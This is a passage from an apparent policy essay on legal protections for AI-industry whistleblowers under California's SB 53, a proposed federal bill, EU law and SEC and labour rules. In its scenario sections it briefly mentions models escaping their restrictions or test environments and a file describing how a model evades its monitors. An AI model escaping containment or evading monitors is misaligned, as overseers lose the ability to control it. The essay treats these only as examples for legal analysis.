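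All employees can report breaches of SB 53 itself, because the general statute covers any violation of law. This matters most at large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about it. An employee who finds that such a company has ignored its plan can therefore report a violation. The company may still weaken the plan if it publishes a justification.

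Under SB 53, covered employees may take their concerns to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. LawAI warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. The law does not expressly protect going public, even in an emergency.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith what she reports, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she had reasonable cause for that belief. An honest but poorly founded report could therefore leave her open to retaliation if the company identifies her. LawAI thinks companies can probably identify many of the people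 who report, especially if few people may use the channel.

The rules on proof favour employees who sue. According to FindLaw's text of the section, current in January 2026, an employee must first show that retaliation more likely than not contributed to what happened to her. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues in deciding whether to grant it. If she wins, the company may have to pay her legal fees. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which would not deter a large developer.

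Sayidali and colleagues describe a dismissal where these rules could matter. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male employee, not for her concerns. She denies the accusation. SB 53 would put a heavy burden on OpenAI only if her complaint qualified for protection. A warning about a product's effects on children would rarely meet the catastrophic-risk test, so she would probably need to have reported a breach of the law.

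### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect more people and a wider range of warnings. Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with five other senators from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and contractors of almost any business, probably including nonprofit institutes.

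Under Grassley's bill, whistleblowers could report violations of federal law involving AI, or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could also report a security lapse that might let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system. Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo, which warned that foreign governments could steal OpenAI's models, fits that description closely, but OpenAI dismissed him a year before Grassley introduced the bill.

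The U.S. Senate text would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, supervisors and colleagues with authority to act. A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could sue in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first.

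The bill has not become law. In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described the bill as still pending on 5 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers were still arguing that month over what to add to the defence bill. If Congress passes neither Grassley's bill nor the amendment before its term ends in early January, supporters will have to start again in the next Congress.

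### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive (*Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, 2019) protects people who report breaches of EU law. Since 2 August 2026, that has included breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Directive covers contractors and suppliers as well as employees, but the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) says it applies only to people whose contracts come under EU law. A researcher employed in San Francisco under California law can report a breach to the EU but cannot count on the Directive to protect her if her employer retaliates.

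The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to AI developers send documents anonymously to the AI Office, the EU body that enforces the Act against those developers. They can also answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without identifying themselves. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within 14 whether it can handle the case, and reports within three months, or six in exceptional cases, on what it has done. A report can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

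The AI Office invites a wider range of reports than the Directive protects. According to AIWI, people may use the tool to describe activities that could endanger health or public trust, even if these are not violations. The Directive protects them only if they report a breach. An employee who reports something else may therefore be protected only by confidentiality.

The Directive sets minimum standards that each member state turns into national law, so the remedies vary by country. It prohibits some forms of retaliation that American lawmakers rarely mention, including sending an employee for psychiatric assessment. LawAI notes that the Directive also protects family members, which SB 53 does not. This protection would matter around San Francisco, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

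### Limits on contracts that silence staff

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make contracts that stop covered employees from reporting to the people the law lists. An older rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the agency about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

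In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* summarises their allegations that the agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, required workers to get the company's approval before disclosing information to federal authorities, and made them give up rewards for whistleblowing. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements. It is unclear what the SEC did about the complaint, because it usually keeps its investigations confidential. The company's correction doesn't establish that the earlier terms were illegal.

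The rule could help some critics as AI companies prepare to sell shares to the public. According to Legal 500, the SEC has settled charges against two investment advisers over their claims about using AI. If a company told investors that its safety research had solved a problem while its own scientists reported the opposite, one of those scientists might also have a securities violation to report. But the rule protects what the scientist tells the SEC, not an interview like the one in which Kokotajlo called OpenAI reckless.

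American labour law can protect some public criticism. The National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees the right to act together over pay and working conditions, with or without a union. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board ruled that an employer breaks the law merely by offering such employees severance pay in return for broad promises of confidentiality and non-disparagement. But the Act excludes supervisors and contractors, and the board often reverses its rulings when its membership changes.

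The Act also protects criticism of an employer's product less than complaints about working conditions. During a contract dispute, technicians at a television station handed out leaflets that attacked its programmes but did not mention the dispute. In 1953 the Supreme Court held that the station could dismiss them for disloyalty. AI employees who jointly demand fairer exit terms therefore have a stronger claim to protection than those who jointly announce that their company's next model could kill everyone. The second group might argue that the model endangers them too, but a court could easily decide that this isn't a complaint about working conditions.

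| Law | Who is covered | What they may disclose | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's general statute | Employees, not contractors | Suspected violations of law | Public authorities; managers or colleagues able to act | Lawsuit; state fine of up to $10,000 |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers' employees responsible for safety risks | Specific danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues able to act | Lawsuit with a favourable burden of proof; temporary court orders |
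| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Employees and contractors, current or former | Federal violations, security lapses, failure to respond to a specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers or colleagues able to act | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | People working under EU-law contracts | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Internal channels and authorities; the public in some cases | Depends on the member state |
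| SEC rule | Anyone | Possible securities violations | The SEC | SEC action against whoever impedes the report |
| National Labor Relations Act | Most employees acting together, not supervisors | Pay and working conditions | Colleagues and, within limits, the public | Complaint to the board, which can order reinstatement |

### A researcher who thinks the plan is worthless

Suppose a mathematician tells the director of her institute that its theorems will never help anyone control a real AI system, and he fires her for saying so. California's general statute does not protect her, because futile research is legal. SB 53 would not protect her even if she worked for a frontier developer, because useless research is not in itself a danger. The federal bill and the Directive would not protect her either.

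She would have more legal protection if someone had lied. If a director privately agreed with her but told donors the work was succeeding, that might be fraud, which she could report under the general statute. If she worked at a large frontier developer, she could report the company for publishing a plan that listed research as protection against catastrophe when its managers knew the research was useless. In both cases the law would protect her report of the false statement, but not her low opinion of the research.

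There is a good reason for the gap in legal protection for critics of the mission. If an employee could sue whenever her employer dismissed her for doubting the research plan, a court would have to decide whether her doubt or her poor work had caused the dismissal. A director also has to be able to replace someone who refuses to work on the agreed project.

### An employee who thinks the company is reckless

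Suppose an engineer believes that her company is risking everyone's lives by racing to build an AI that can improve itself, but the company is breaking no law. SB 53 might protect her if her job includes addressing safety risks and she reports her concern to the attorney general. She would need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific danger. That would be harder to show if she argued only that racing makes extinction more likely than if she could point to a test in which a model escaped its restrictions.

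Coxon's job was training models, so he may not have qualified as a covered employee, and he made his case on social media. Hubinger leads safety research at Anthropic and is more likely to count as covered, but he also spoke publicly, so Anthropic's tolerance protected him more than SB 53 did.

The federal bill would extend protection to engineers in any role. Its phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law on government employees. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court said that judges should weigh how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen and how serious it would be. Extinction would be the most serious harm possible, but the engineer would have trouble proving how likely it is or when it might happen. Evidence about a particular model would help her more than an argument against the AI race as a whole.

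The AI Act makes some recklessness illegal, because it requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the large-scale risks those models create. If the engineer worked in Paris under a French contract, she could report her company for failing to do so. Her view that nobody should build such models would still not count as a report of a breach, because the Act allows companies to build them.

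### An employee who sends details to an outside evaluator

Suppose a safety researcher thinks a new model design will make dangerous behaviour harder to detect, and sends a description of the design to a nonprofit evaluator without permission. The evaluator may understand the problem better than any official, but neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists private evaluators among the people an employee may tell. LawAI says SB 53 also doesn't protect evaluators from retaliation when they report a danger.

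Protection under trade-secret law also depends on who receives the disclosure. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That immunity does not cover disclosure to a journalist or an evaluator. If the researcher suspected a crime, she could safely send the design to a lawyer for that purpose but could be liable for sending the same file to METR.

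Lawmakers have some reason to protect disclosures to government agencies more than disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators. An agency can order a company to hand over evidence or fix a problem, and its officials usually have a legal duty to keep secrets. A journalist's job is to publish, and an evaluator can only advise. However, the agency may have no one who understands the material, so the best-protected disclosure may also be the least likely to lead to a correct diagnosis of the problem.

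Of these whistleblowing laws, only the Directive expressly protects some disclosures to the public. Article 15 protects people who go public after reporting to the authorities and receiving no appropriate response in time. It also protects people who go public without reporting first if they reasonably believe that a breach poses an imminent or manifest danger, such as a risk of irreversible damage, or that reporting to the authorities would bring retaliation. Telling an evaluator might count as a public disclosure, but the information would still have to concern a breach of EU law.

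Korbak and Balesni's legal position therefore depended on whether OpenAI had authorised what they told outsiders. The company's permission would have been their best defence. Without it, good intentions and a competent recipient would probably not have given them a whistleblower claim.

### Should the law protect warnings of lawful danger?

Like the "Right to Warn" signatories, Sayidali and colleagues argue that the law should protect employees who warn about AI risks, because many of those risks are not yet illegal. They imagine an employee who warned a government body, before the attack on Hugging Face, that OpenAI's test environment might not contain its models. They write that it is unclear whether current law would have protected her. Even SB 53 would have required her to foresee more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

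The federal bill would protect employees who report substantial and specific dangers, a standard that has covered government employees for decades and that New York already applies to private-sector workers. Sayidali and colleagues add that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. This experience makes a flood of vague complaints to agencies less likely, though a warning about an unsafe building is easier to check than one about a model that does not yet exist.

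The main argument against extending protection is that an employee who is wrong about the danger may still reveal real secrets. A file that explains how a model evades its monitors could help a rival or a hostile state, and a government office that collected such files would attract spies. A company might respond by letting fewer employees see sensitive work, which would leave fewer people able to notice a mistake. An underperforming employee who expected to lose her job could also raise a warning so that she could later claim retaliation.

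Careful drafting can partly answer this objection. A law could protect only disclosures that an employee reasonably needed to make, and only those made to officials with secure systems and the expertise to judge them. The federal bill already protects only "lawful" acts and does not cover disclosures to journalists or the public. It does not ensure that anyone acts on a warning. LawAI sees the same problem in California, where the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if a company has broken no law.

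On balance, the argument for protecting warnings to authorities seems stronger, because these warnings give a government the facts it needs to decide whether new rules are necessary while limiting who sees the secrets. The argument for protecting the publication of technical details is much weaker, because publication can't be undone. The need to protect secrets is no reason to punish someone who criticises the mission using only public facts, but a ban on non-disparagement clauses would help such a critic more than a wider whistleblower law.

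### Federal proposals to override state law

A federal law could also remove some of the protection that California has just created. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would override, for three years or longer if Congress renewed the provision, state laws on how companies build AI models. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Trahan's office said the draft would bring the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control.

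The draft also contains whistleblower protections, though Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill stronger. The draft's sponsors later divided it into 11 bills. The one on severe risks, the FRONTIER Act, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Democrats then won majorities in both houses of the next Congress. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects them to press for safety rules but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain, because a Republican president will still be in office.

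According to Wiblin, the federal bill that Anthropic drafted, and has promised to rewrite in part, would also have stopped states from requiring companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. Overriding state law in this way could weaken whistleblower protection even if California's Labor Code stayed the same. The code's general whistleblower statute protects employees who report violations. If a company no longer had a legal duty to publish and follow a safety plan, an employee who found that it had ignored its plan might have no violation to report.
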